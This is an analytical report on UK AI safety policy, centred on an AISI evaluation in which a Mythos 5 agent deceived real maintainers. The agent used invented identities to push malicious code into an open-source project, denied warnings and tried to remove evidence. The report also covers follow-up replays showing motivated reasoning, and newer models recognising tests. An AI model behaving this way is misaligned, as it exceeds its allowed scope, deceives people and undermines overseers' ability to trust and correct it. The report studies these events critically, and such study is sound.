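Measures of safeguard strength, such as the 40-fold rise in jailbreaking time that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology publicised, do not show whether alignment is improving either. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks, compared with 96.23% for Sol, so about 18 times fewer succeeded. But in AISI's simulation, Astra was more likely than Sol to attack other people's software without any attacker telling it to.

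### What a useful series would look like

A few figures published together every year could show a trend, though no single figure would be enough. AISI is well placed to produce them because it tests models from several companies. It could keep a bank of secret scenarios, run them on each new model and some older ones, and replace only part of the bank each year so that results could be compared over time. For each model, it could report how often the model attempted something forbidden, how often it succeeded, how serious the worst cases were, and how often it recognised that it was being tested. AISI could also plant known examples of misbehaviour in the transcripts and publish the share its monitors caught.

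A fall in measured misbehaviour would be fairly good evidence that alignment is improving if monitors still caught the same share of planted examples and models recognised the tests no more often than before. If the monitors caught a smaller share, nobody could tell from the fall whether alignment was improving or getting worse.

AISI already does parts of this. It checked its cheating monitor against examples that people had found by hand, and it ran two older OpenAI models through the same simulation as Astra. A regular series of measurements would still cover only the kinds of failure someone had thought to look for. AISI built its September simulation after models had attacked real software projects, and it wrote that spotting failures unseen in earlier models is "an urgent and open technical question".

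## What did the UK institute disclose when its own test went wrong?

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, including an attack on a software project from AISI's own research systems. AISI discovered this on 28 July and told the public on 4 August. In October it published an update on its security, and then a study of why the main model involved had behaved as it did.

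### What the agents did

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent has to find a protected piece of data. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. According to OpenAI's account of the incident (2026), the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. The agents also had open internet access to download tools, but nobody had told them what else they could do with it. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full abilities.

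In the most serious run, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and chose an open-source project unrelated to AISI. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code accepted into the project. It invented people to vouch for the code and wrote to the maintainers under false names. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and tried to remove the evidence. The maintainer rejected the code.

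AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The Hacker News warned that 17 against 2 is "a count, not a rate". The share of runs with an unsanctioned action was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol, but these rates are hard to compare because the agents did not act independently. Some of them used accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left online. One of Sol's two actions involved an access token that another company's agent had left in public, so Sol might have behaved better if AISI had tested it alone.

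### The incident report

AISI published a summary on its website and a technical report, which Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* described as 35 pages long and "admirably thorough". AISI said its security team had noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour, but by then the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days. It admitted that it had relied on general security monitoring and had not monitored the test itself as it ran.

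AISI attributed the deception to the model, which had pursued its task persistently and had not been instructed to deceive anyone. The institute had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It also blamed its own decision to allow open internet access, which it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI didn't think this fully explained the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

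AISI was much less certain about what the model had understood. It could not say when the agent knew that it was acting in the real world, and called its evidence so far "a mixed picture". In examples Obsolete picked out from the technical report, the agent ruled out one method early on because it would cause real-world harm, but later concluded that the consequences were "genuine" and carried on. AISI also could not say how likely such behaviour was in other settings, and claimed only that it was "possible, sustained, and new".

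Some of AISI's wording made the incident sound better than it was. AISI wrote that it had occurred in "a controlled evaluation", but the agent had sent messages to strangers while nobody was watching. It also called this "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", although it had found the deception by accident while measuring hacking skill. It described the attempts as unsuccessful, adding that some actions had a limited real-world effect in contained circumstances. In the technical report, AISI disclosed that the agent had briefly gained access to an isolated environment where a suspicious user was examining the malicious code.

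According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, AISI reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages, and began scanning about 40,000 older test samples for similar behaviour. It also planned an independent review by METR.

### The October update on security

In August, AISI promised tighter network controls and live monitoring, and said staff would have to justify internet access each time. On 1 October, it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, about the changes it had made to its tests and the work that remained. Later that month, the Italian technology site Punto Informatico reported in *Claude Mythos 5* that the institute had decided to run future evaluations without internet access, which would be stricter than the August promise.

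AISI had allowed internet access because human attackers have it, so a test without it may underestimate what attackers could do with a model. The institute did not present the work as finished, and three weeks later its researchers were still expanding it.

### The study of why the model did it

The third disclosure, on 23 October, revealed the most about alignment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested whether the model had attacked a real person because it sincerely believed that person was part of the exercise.

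An agent on a long task periodically replaces its full record with a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the target. The replays were simulated, so the model could not harm anyone.

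After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. Since explicit prohibition prevented most of the attacks after evidence of harm had prevented none, AISI's failure to give clear instructions in July seems to have mattered a good deal, though a well-aligned model should not have needed them.

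Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured conclusions that allowed it to continue. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had only been careless, some of its mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion.

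Six of the seven models in these replays often attacked even though they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Anthropic also ran replays in a separate analysis published the same day. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

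AISI's researchers also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, but Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. The researchers therefore declined to attribute the drop to better alignment.

Compared with the August report, this study put more of the blame on the model, although it still called secure test environments essential. The researchers were confident in their main findings about Mythos 5 but much less so about the cause. They suspected training that rewards models for completing tasks, but acknowledged that their evidence was "relatively indirect" because they lacked details of how Anthropic had trained the model. They studied only hacking tasks and relied heavily on the models'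 written reasoning, which nobody can fully verify.

### What readers of the press learnt

Most of the coverage made clear that the incident happened during a test. New Vision's *Anthropic AI used fake identities to target real people in UK test* (2026), an agency story in a Ugandan newspaper, mentioned the test in its headline and first sentence. But someone who saw only the headline and summary of ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) would not have known that it was a test.

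News articles usually mentioned the unusual test conditions further down. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* noted that the models ran without the restrictions used in commercial products. NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Models Created Fake Profiles To Trick Real People* explained that the institute had intentionally provided internet access and that ordinary users would not encounter these conditions.

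Fewer readers learnt that the institute had made mistakes. NDTV did not mention the lack of live monitoring, and wrongly reported that human reviewers had stopped every attempt. One of Sol's attempts failed because its set-up did not work. Civil Service World's headline, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, can be read as describing somebody else's test. The Record, however, quoted AISI's admission that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* covered the missing monitoring, the faulty prompts and the deliberate internet access.

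"Went rogue" was a popular description of the incident. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the phrase risks hiding the human decisions that made the incident possible. Obsolete wrote that the institute "lost control", which at least makes the institute the subject of the sentence.

The October study was harder to report. The headline of The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* ended with "despite warnings". A reader could easily conclude that AISI had warned the model during the incident and that it had kept attacking people anyway. The warnings came months later, in simulated replays. The newspaper reported that evidence of harm had not stopped the model, but omitted that an explicit prohibition usually had.

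The article also appeared to contradict itself. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but the newspaper reported that one of the company's monitors would probably have missed it. Järviniemi and colleagues had made clear that what the monitor would probably have missed was a different incident, at Anthropic itself.

### Did the incident damage the institute's authority?

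Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, criticized the lack of monitoring in this and similar incidents, saying, "You just don't test without monitoring." Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled filters that AISI's report described.

AISI also had reason to expect trouble. Obsolete asked why AISI was running such a test four days after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 21 July, also four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI itself had reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. An institute that advises others on containing AI agents should have acted on its own findings sooner.

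Others viewed the institute's conduct fairly favorably. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and said disclosing the incident was the right decision, though he agreed that monitoring should have been in place from the start. The Decoder pointed out that critics who accuse AI companies of exaggerating risks would find it harder to accuse a government body of the same thing. That is a reasonable point, although an institute set up to find dangers also benefits when it finds one.

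AISI could not have kept the incident entirely secret, because it had to notify GitHub, which hosted the project, and a member of the public had already complained about the code there. It could have published only a few paragraphs about an attempted attack by a faulty model, but it explained its own errors within a week and later published the detailed study. The government was less open. AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American, and the Cabinet Office did not immediately answer when The Record asked whether anyone had contacted the police.

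The incident probably weakened AISI's authority as a tester but made it a more credible source of information. Its credibility matters more to the public, because people have more reason to trust what a body says about other organizations' failures if it also reports its own.

The companies might have been expected to care more about the first, because they decide whether to give AISI access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) noted that AISI had given the model internet access deliberately, unlike the testers in three earlier incidents. When Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from British testers in September, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* mentioned the July incident. But the White House had also reportedly asked companies to hold models back. By 23 October AISI had published results for Mythos 5.1, so any loss of trust evidently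 did not end the cooperation.

### Parliament's questions about reporting

On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, and whether he thought them adequate. She also asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough or whether the government was considering new legal duties. She wanted a reply by 18 September and planned to publish it.

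The letter did not mention AISI's own incident, which the institute had disclosed exactly a month earlier. The omission is surprising because the incident raises the same question about a public body. OpenAI learnt of its model's part in the incident on 3 August, six days after AISI discovered the problem and one day before the public learnt of it. A legal duty could set a deadline for telling the people affected, the developers and the public. The changes to incident-reporting law that Narayan announced in October would leave public bodies such as AISI uncovered if they applied only to companies.

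In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for a registry of significant safety incidents and independent oversight, according to Kumari. A registry would let outsiders compare incidents.

### What one incident can say about alignment

One case is enough to show that a model can deceive strangers without anyone telling it to. Before July, a sceptic could reasonably have said that models did this only in scenarios researchers invented.

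OpenAI and Anthropic both replied, correctly, that the test did not reflect ordinary use, but that point is mostly about safeguards. The missing classifiers help explain why nothing stopped Mythos 5, but not why it deceived a maintainer who had nothing to do with its task.

Mitchell offered a simpler explanation: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." This is unconvincing because the agent went beyond the networks it was told to attack. Misunderstanding the task can't be the whole explanation either, because in the replays Mythos 5 could often say that attacking the maintainer was out of scope.

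The public cannot infer from this incident how often AI models misbehave in ordinary use. All 19 actions came from one kind of task over four days, and most belonged to a single chain of events. Asking a chatbot to plan a holiday is very different from giving an agent a nearly impossible hacking task, open internet access and several days to work on it. The incident is more relevant to a company that leaves an agent to work unsupervised on a difficult project.

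Readers also learn little from it about whether alignment is getting better or worse. Follow-up tests can help, but their results vary widely. In AISI's simulations, attempted attacks almost disappeared between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a different assessment by Anthropic, reported by eWeek, the older model took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of simulated runs and the newer one in about 30%. Both results favour Mythos 5.1, but only the first makes the problem look almost solved. Anthropic cautioned that its test does not predict how the models will behave in the real world.

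## How has the UK's official account of alignment changed since 2023?

In October 2023, the British government published a discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI. According to the paper, there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI systems, though many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely. In a speech on AI the same week, Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, told people not to lose sleep over this risk and said he did not want to be alarmist.

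On 30 November 2026, a day after receiving a letter from AISI, Andy Burnham told the senior MPs of the Liaison Committee that AI was at a "tipping point" and could become a technology that does significant harm. Since 2023, the evidence about how fast AI is advancing and the way prime ministers talk about AI have both changed a great deal, but the official account of alignment has changed much less.

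### What ministers said in between

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, spoke mostly about misuse when he renamed AISI in February 2025. But in a letter to Parliament that year, *Letter AI Security Institute*, he also raised possible risks "from the models themselves" and admitted that nobody yet knew their full extent. This describes misalignment, although Kyle was passing on a warning from the first International AI Safety Report, not an AISI finding. By December the government was emphasising good news again, announcing that safeguards "are improving".

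Burnham showed little interest in AI at first. Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, published shortly before Burnham took office in July 2026, reported that he and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. One official later had the impression that Burnham had not cared about AI at all when he took office, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico analysis.

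In September MPs questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*), a much milder description of the danger than Hubinger's. Later that month Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to negotiate a global agreement on AI. He presented the country as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

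Parliament was also pressing the government. In October, MPs began a long-term inquiry by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

### The letter of 29 November 2026

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is a four-page letter from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell. According to enikos.gr, a source told Politico that Burnham had asked AISI to set out its most acute concerns in time for his appearance before the committee. The request followed a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. A letter answering such a request will naturally focus more on dangers than a general survey would,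 although the two directors also gave reasons why they might be wrong.

Their main subject was AI that builds AI. They wrote that companies are "now using AI to build their next models" and that there is evidence this is speeding up development (quoted by Self, 2026, in *Burnham*). They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go and whether it would lead to recursive self-improvement.

The Russian business magazine Inc. Russia summarized their evidence in detail. Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in fewer than 1% of the company's research tasks in February 2026 and in 26% by August. More than 90% of the research substantially involved AI, though Anthropic had not yet seen AI develop a new model entirely on its own. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour working days of work each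 day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

These figures matter for oversight even if AI never builds a successor on its own. Someone who is responsible for 48 hours of work a day and spends eight hours checking it has ten minutes for each hour of work. At the start of the year, the same person could have checked everything without rushing. The directors argued that companies in this position will have to hand some of the checking to other AI systems, and that mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. They also pointed out that companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Governments could therefore learn late what the most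 capable models can do.

The directors admitted that they did not know when development would speed up or by how much. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow it, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of their figures were the companies' internal estimates. The rise from under 1% to 26% is large, but it depends on how Anthropic decides who did most of the work on a task, which outsiders can't easily check.

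They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also told Burnham that no known method can fully ensure that AI models always act as their developers intend, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a summary of a German television report. This comes closest to a direct statement about alignment of everything quoted from the letter.

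The directors ended by arguing that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". This is a good reason to prepare early, because a government that waits for proof may get it too late to act. But it is not a reason to think an acceleration is coming, since the same argument would apply in a year when none was. The case for expecting one depends on the companies' figures.

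### What "no reliable evidence" means

The directors claimed that there is no reliable evidence that safety techniques will work, not that they will fail. Similarly, a footbridge that engineers have tested only with crowds of people might hold a lorry, but a sensible driver would wait for the calculations before crossing.

Weaker evidence could support the word "reliable". For example, some techniques have kept working over several generations of models. "Adequate" is vaguer, because a technique might be adequate for a chatbot but far from adequate for an agent that trains its own successor.

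AISI has tested models for three years and funds alignment research, so its failure to find reliable evidence means more than a newcomer's would. But nobody can test a technique on systems that do not exist yet. The sentence would have been just as true in October 2023. It is more worrying now mainly because the more capable systems may arrive sooner.

HeadTopics opened its summary by reporting that no reliable methods of control exist. This is stronger than the directors' claim, which was about the evidence for the methods and how far they would work with future systems. An AI-generated summary on The Straits Times website weakened the claim by changing "no reliable evidence" to "no reliable proof", since a technique can have plenty of evidence behind it and still lack proof.

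### How one sentence travelled

In the letter's most quoted sentence, De Zoete and Burnikell warned that AI "could advance faster" than people's ability to oversee and control it, and that the harm might be significant. They limited this warning with two phrases, "on the current course" and "though remain highly uncertain".

The directors believed only that something could happen, and were highly uncertain even about that, so readers can't work out a probability from their statement.

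Burnham read it to the committee with all its hedges, according to the official transcript, the House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He had already read out the passage about how uncertain recursive self-improvement was. Between the two passages, he added his own comment that the prospect appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript puts this comment outside the quotation marks, but listeners could not hear where the quotation ended. Reuters, in the story carried by The Straits Times, attributed the comment to AISI, but the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) correctly attributed it to Burnham.

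10 Downing Street's press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, does not include the sentence or the words "highly uncertain". In it, Burnham warns that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point" as AI advances towards systems that could build themselves. He also says frontier models are advancing "much faster than anyone expected", which is hard to defend, since some people had expected very fast progress. Elsewhere, the release says more carefully that "it looks like we could be approaching" a moment when AI development involves little or no human work. Downing Street based that on Burnham's conversations with AISI and company leaders, but did not separate what each had told him.

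The Prime Minister's Office put this release online at 3.14 pm, only ten minutes before it posted the letter. Anyone watching the hearing could have heard the original wording, but a journalist in a hurry could have relied on the release, which left out AISI's main reservation.

Most journalists who quoted the sentence worked from what Burnham had read out, so many of them kept the reservation. Self quoted it in full, as did LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. The Associated Press changed "remain highly uncertain" to "is not certain", which can mean much less doubt, since someone who is 95% sure of something is also not certain of it. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* applied "highly uncertain" to the pace of progress and reported the rest of the sentence as an unqualified warning.

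The changes were larger in other countries. The Azerbaijani news agency Report, citing Sky News in *Бернем* (2026), quoted the sentence without its reservation and did not mark the omission. Polish Express wrote in *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI. Sytuacja jest alarmująca* that, according to the Prime Minister's own advisers, AI was close to escaping human control. The table compares these versions.

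| Version | Treatment of the sentence | "Highly uncertain" | "On the current course" | "Could" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham to the committee | Read out in full | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 10 Downing Street | Left out | Lost | Lost | Only in other sentences |
| LBC | Quoted in full | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The Straits Times | Quoted in full; paraphrased in headline | Lost in headline | Lost in headline | Kept |
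| Associated Press | Quoted, with a new opening | Became "not certain" | Kept | Kept |
| IBTimes UK | Paraphrased | Moved to the pace of progress | Kept | Kept |
| ITPro | Paraphrased | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Report | Quoted in part | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Polish Express | Overstated, then quoted in part | Lost | Only in the quotation | Only in the quotation |

"Could" remained almost everywhere, probably because it is part of the verb and a writer who removes it has to rewrite the sentence. "Though remain highly uncertain" sits between two commas, so an editor can delete it to save space without changing the rest of the sentence, but it was the only phrase that showed readers how unsure AISI was.

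ITPro claimed in its headline that AI could "soon" operate without human control, but the directors' sentence gave no date for this and described oversight falling behind, which could happen gradually.

Burnham also told the committee that attackers had used AI tools against the DWP, and that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. This is evidence about misuse, not alignment. Burnham discussed both subjects in the same answer, and most news stories also combined them, so a reader could easily conclude that the attack was an example of AI getting out of control.

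### The Cabinet committee and the Manchester Compact

Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. He had already announced his aim of a global agreement in September. According to enikos.gr, Liz Kendall, technology secretary until the summer, told Politico that the government had discussed putting AI at the centre of the G20 presidency before Burnham became Prime Minister. The letter therefore can't have prompted the plan, but it made the plan seem more urgent and gave Burnham an expert body to cite.

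The Compact would rest on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, while developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The first of these requires both alignment and control, which is ambitious given that Burnham's own advisers had just told him that no known method can fully ensure alignment. It makes sense as a goal, or as a condition for releasing more capable systems, but no government today could promise to meet it.

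The guardrail on informing the public is closer to what safety institutes do. As Burnham explained it, though, the duties fall on developers, who must disclose what they know and report incidents. He did not commit governments to publishing their own test results, or AISI to telling the public what it tells ministers, even though AISI also holds back a good deal. Burnham did publish the letter the day after he received it, and followed it that evening with his own two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

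Burnham suggested to MPs that the independent experts might work inside AI companies. 10 Downing Street left this out of its release, perhaps because it is the part companies would be most likely to resist. Some companies, though, have already let outside evaluators in.

AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Inc. Russia reported that the proposals would be draft voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research, and managing risk. Each developer currently decides how much danger is acceptable in its own products, and outsiders often cannot check whether it keeps to its limits. Britain is also offering AISI's expertise to other countries.

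Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to respond, but he hopes the G20 will agree the Compact that same month. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British prime ministers, told Politico that he expected only something very general in Miami, such as a speech, with detailed talks to follow in 2027. AISI says recursive self-improvement could be well under way before anyone has clear evidence of it, so a year is a long time to spend on preparatory meetings.

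### Reactions

Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a cross-party parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed a great deal more work. Someone familiar with the preparations told Politico that Burnham's team had put them together hurriedly over the weekend. One Labour MP called the British approach a mess and complained that neither Washington nor Beijing had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

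More cynical officials suggested that Burnham had simply needed some news for a 90-minute hearing. His allies rejected this, and a senior official insisted that Burnham would not intervene on this scale without thinking hard about the subject. Both accounts may be partly true. Wanting a good announcement would explain the letter's timing but would not make its contents less accurate.

Others doubted that companies would cooperate unless forced. Stuart Harvey, who runs the software company Datactics, told ITPro that labs were unlikely to let the world look inside voluntarily, and that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. The MP Liam Byrne, whose committee had published its own report on AI safety two weeks earlier, welcomed the four principles during the hearing. But he objected that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an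 outside evaluator's report on how it uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to the leading companies, and that even they were becoming worried about the lack of guardrails. His reply described their mood fairly but did not include a promise from any of them.

The biggest obstacle is securing support abroad. Krasodomski (2026) argued in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the country could lead on guardrails but needed the United States and China on board. In September, President Trump had posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. At the hearing, Burnham tried to soften the disagreement by calling "guardrails" Trump's own word. Some officials hope to start with technical standards that companies could largely supervise themselves, and to seek a formal agreement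 later. But Andrew Strait, who worked on society's resilience to AI at AISI until August, told Politico that fully developed standards would take years.

Supporters included Kendall, who called Burnham's statement to the committee a very important moment. Four days later King Charles III held a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch a separate set of principles on AI. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia attended, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Under the principles, developers share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but the principles are not intended to shape regulation. Companies' willingness to support them is therefore little evidence of what those companies would accept in a binding compact.

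### What changed in the evidence, and what only in the tone

The government's 2023 and 2026 statements are about different things, so they don't show that it has moved from thinking a catastrophe highly unlikely to thinking one likely. It has never published a probability of its own. In 2023 it reported what many experts thought about an existential threat. In 2026 AISI gave its own judgement on whether people's ability to control AI would keep up with what AI can do. Control could fall behind and cause serious harm without posing an existential threat, so an official could have agreed with both statements in 2023 and could agree with both today.

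The 2023 paper found too little evidence to rule out that future systems would be dangerous, and AISI could not find reliable evidence that safety techniques would be adequate for such systems. Both findings mean that nobody knows whether these systems would be safe. But the first seems to leave the burden of proof with people who are worried about the danger, while the second puts it on developers to show that their systems are safe. This change matters a good deal for policy, even though no experimental result required it.

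The new evidence is mostly about speed and behaviour. In 2023 the idea that AI might speed up its own development was largely a forecast, but now there are self-reported figures from two leading companies. ITPro noted that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks had fallen to under five months by February 2026. Agents have also deceived and attacked outsiders without being told to, which in 2023 could be discussed only as a possibility. These facts would justify a more worried tone from any government.

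There is less new evidence about whether alignment techniques will work on much more capable systems. AISI's directors told Burnham much the same thing about this as AISI had written eleven months earlier in its summary of the Trends Report, but they had better evidence that such systems were coming. The government's press release on the report had been far more optimistic than AISI's summary, so the biggest change over those eleven months was in what ministers chose to repeat.

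The prime ministers' reassurances changed least. Burnham told MPs that he was not trying "to alarm anybody", and Sunak had said much the same in 2023. Sunak then set up the institute whose letter Burnham was reading, and Burnham credited him for it in the same answer.

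## How can uncertainty be worded so that readers understand it?

AISI's directors told the Prime Minister in November 2026 that they were "highly uncertain" whether people's ability to control AI would keep pace with what AI can do, but they gave no likelihood. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have had to put uncertain judgements into words for decades. Both groups have developed official vocabularies for this, and psychologists have tested some of the phrases on thousands of readers.

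### Likelihood, confidence and disagreement

Likelihood is how probable an outcome is, and confidence is how good the evidence for that judgement is. In AISI's cheating tests, which used hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs. AISI could say with high confidence that if it repeated the test, Sol would cheat in about one run in eight. If an accountant asked how often Sol would take a forbidden shortcut while doing the firm's books, an expert might also answer one in eight, but with low confidence, because the only evidence comes from hacking tasks. One good study of office work could change the expert's estimate to 1% or 40%, whereas another 475 hacking runs would hardly change AISI's.

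Low confidence means that the evidence is weak, not that the outcome is unlikely, though people often confuse the two. A minister who learns that the evidence for a danger is weak may conclude that the danger is small, even though the evidence for that conclusion is equally weak.

An average estimate can hide disagreement among experts. If ten experts all put a risk at 10%, their average is the same as if five said 1% and five said 19%. The split is worth reporting because the two halves must be relying on different evidence or reasoning, and a minister could ask what the difference is. Experts might also agree on an estimate but have little confidence in it, because they all think the evidence is poor.

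Official statements about AI tend to mix up likelihood, confidence and expert agreement. In the Trends Report, AISI called the possibility of losing control "uncertain but taken seriously by many experts". This conveys low confidence and some expert concern, but not how likely loss of control is or what share of experts take it seriously. The 2026 International AI Safety Report called the overall course of AI "deeply uncertain", as Computer Weekly reported, which is also a statement about confidence.

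### Two official vocabularies

The climate panel, the IPCC, has used one scale for confidence and another for likelihood since 2010. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) told the panel's authors to rate their confidence in a finding at one of five levels, from very low to very high. The rating depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far the evidence and the experts agree. Authors who know enough to estimate a probability can then add a likelihood phrase with a fixed meaning.

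British intelligence analysts also use two scales. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes the "probability yardstick", which gives each of seven phrases an approximate percentage range. Analysts separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The subject's complexity and changeability would lower the rating of many judgements about AI, since a finding about one model may not hold for its successor a few months later.

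| Climate panel's phrase | Probability | UK yardstick's phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
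| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |

The climate panel's ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Canada in Changing Climate's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report* also describes them as having "fuzzy boundaries". The British ranges have gaps between them, so no phrase covers a 7% chance. The panel's range for "very unlikely" and the British range for "highly unlikely" meet only at 10%, though most English speakers would treat the two phrases as synonyms. Climate scientists call a 2% chance "very unlikely", while British intelligence analysts call it a "remote chance". Anyone who uses one of these phrases in a report on AI therefore needs to name the scale it comes from.

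According to the UK government, analysts use words instead of numbers because a figure such as 55% would look more precise than their evidence allows. The yardstick also keeps them from writing sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like a judgement without making one. Much official writing about AI risk has this flaw. For example, the directors warn that capabilities "could" outrun control, but "could" covers every probability above zero.

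### What readers make of the words

David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested the climate panel's phrases in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They gave 223 people 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each conveyed. Some saw only the words, some could also consult the panel's conversion table, and others saw a numerical range inside each sentence.

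Readers interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. They took "very likely" to mean less than 90%, the panel's intended minimum, and "very unlikely" to mean more than 10%, its intended maximum. Their interpretations also varied a good deal, partly according to what they already believed about climate change. Seeing the numbers in the sentence helped readers more than having the table available.

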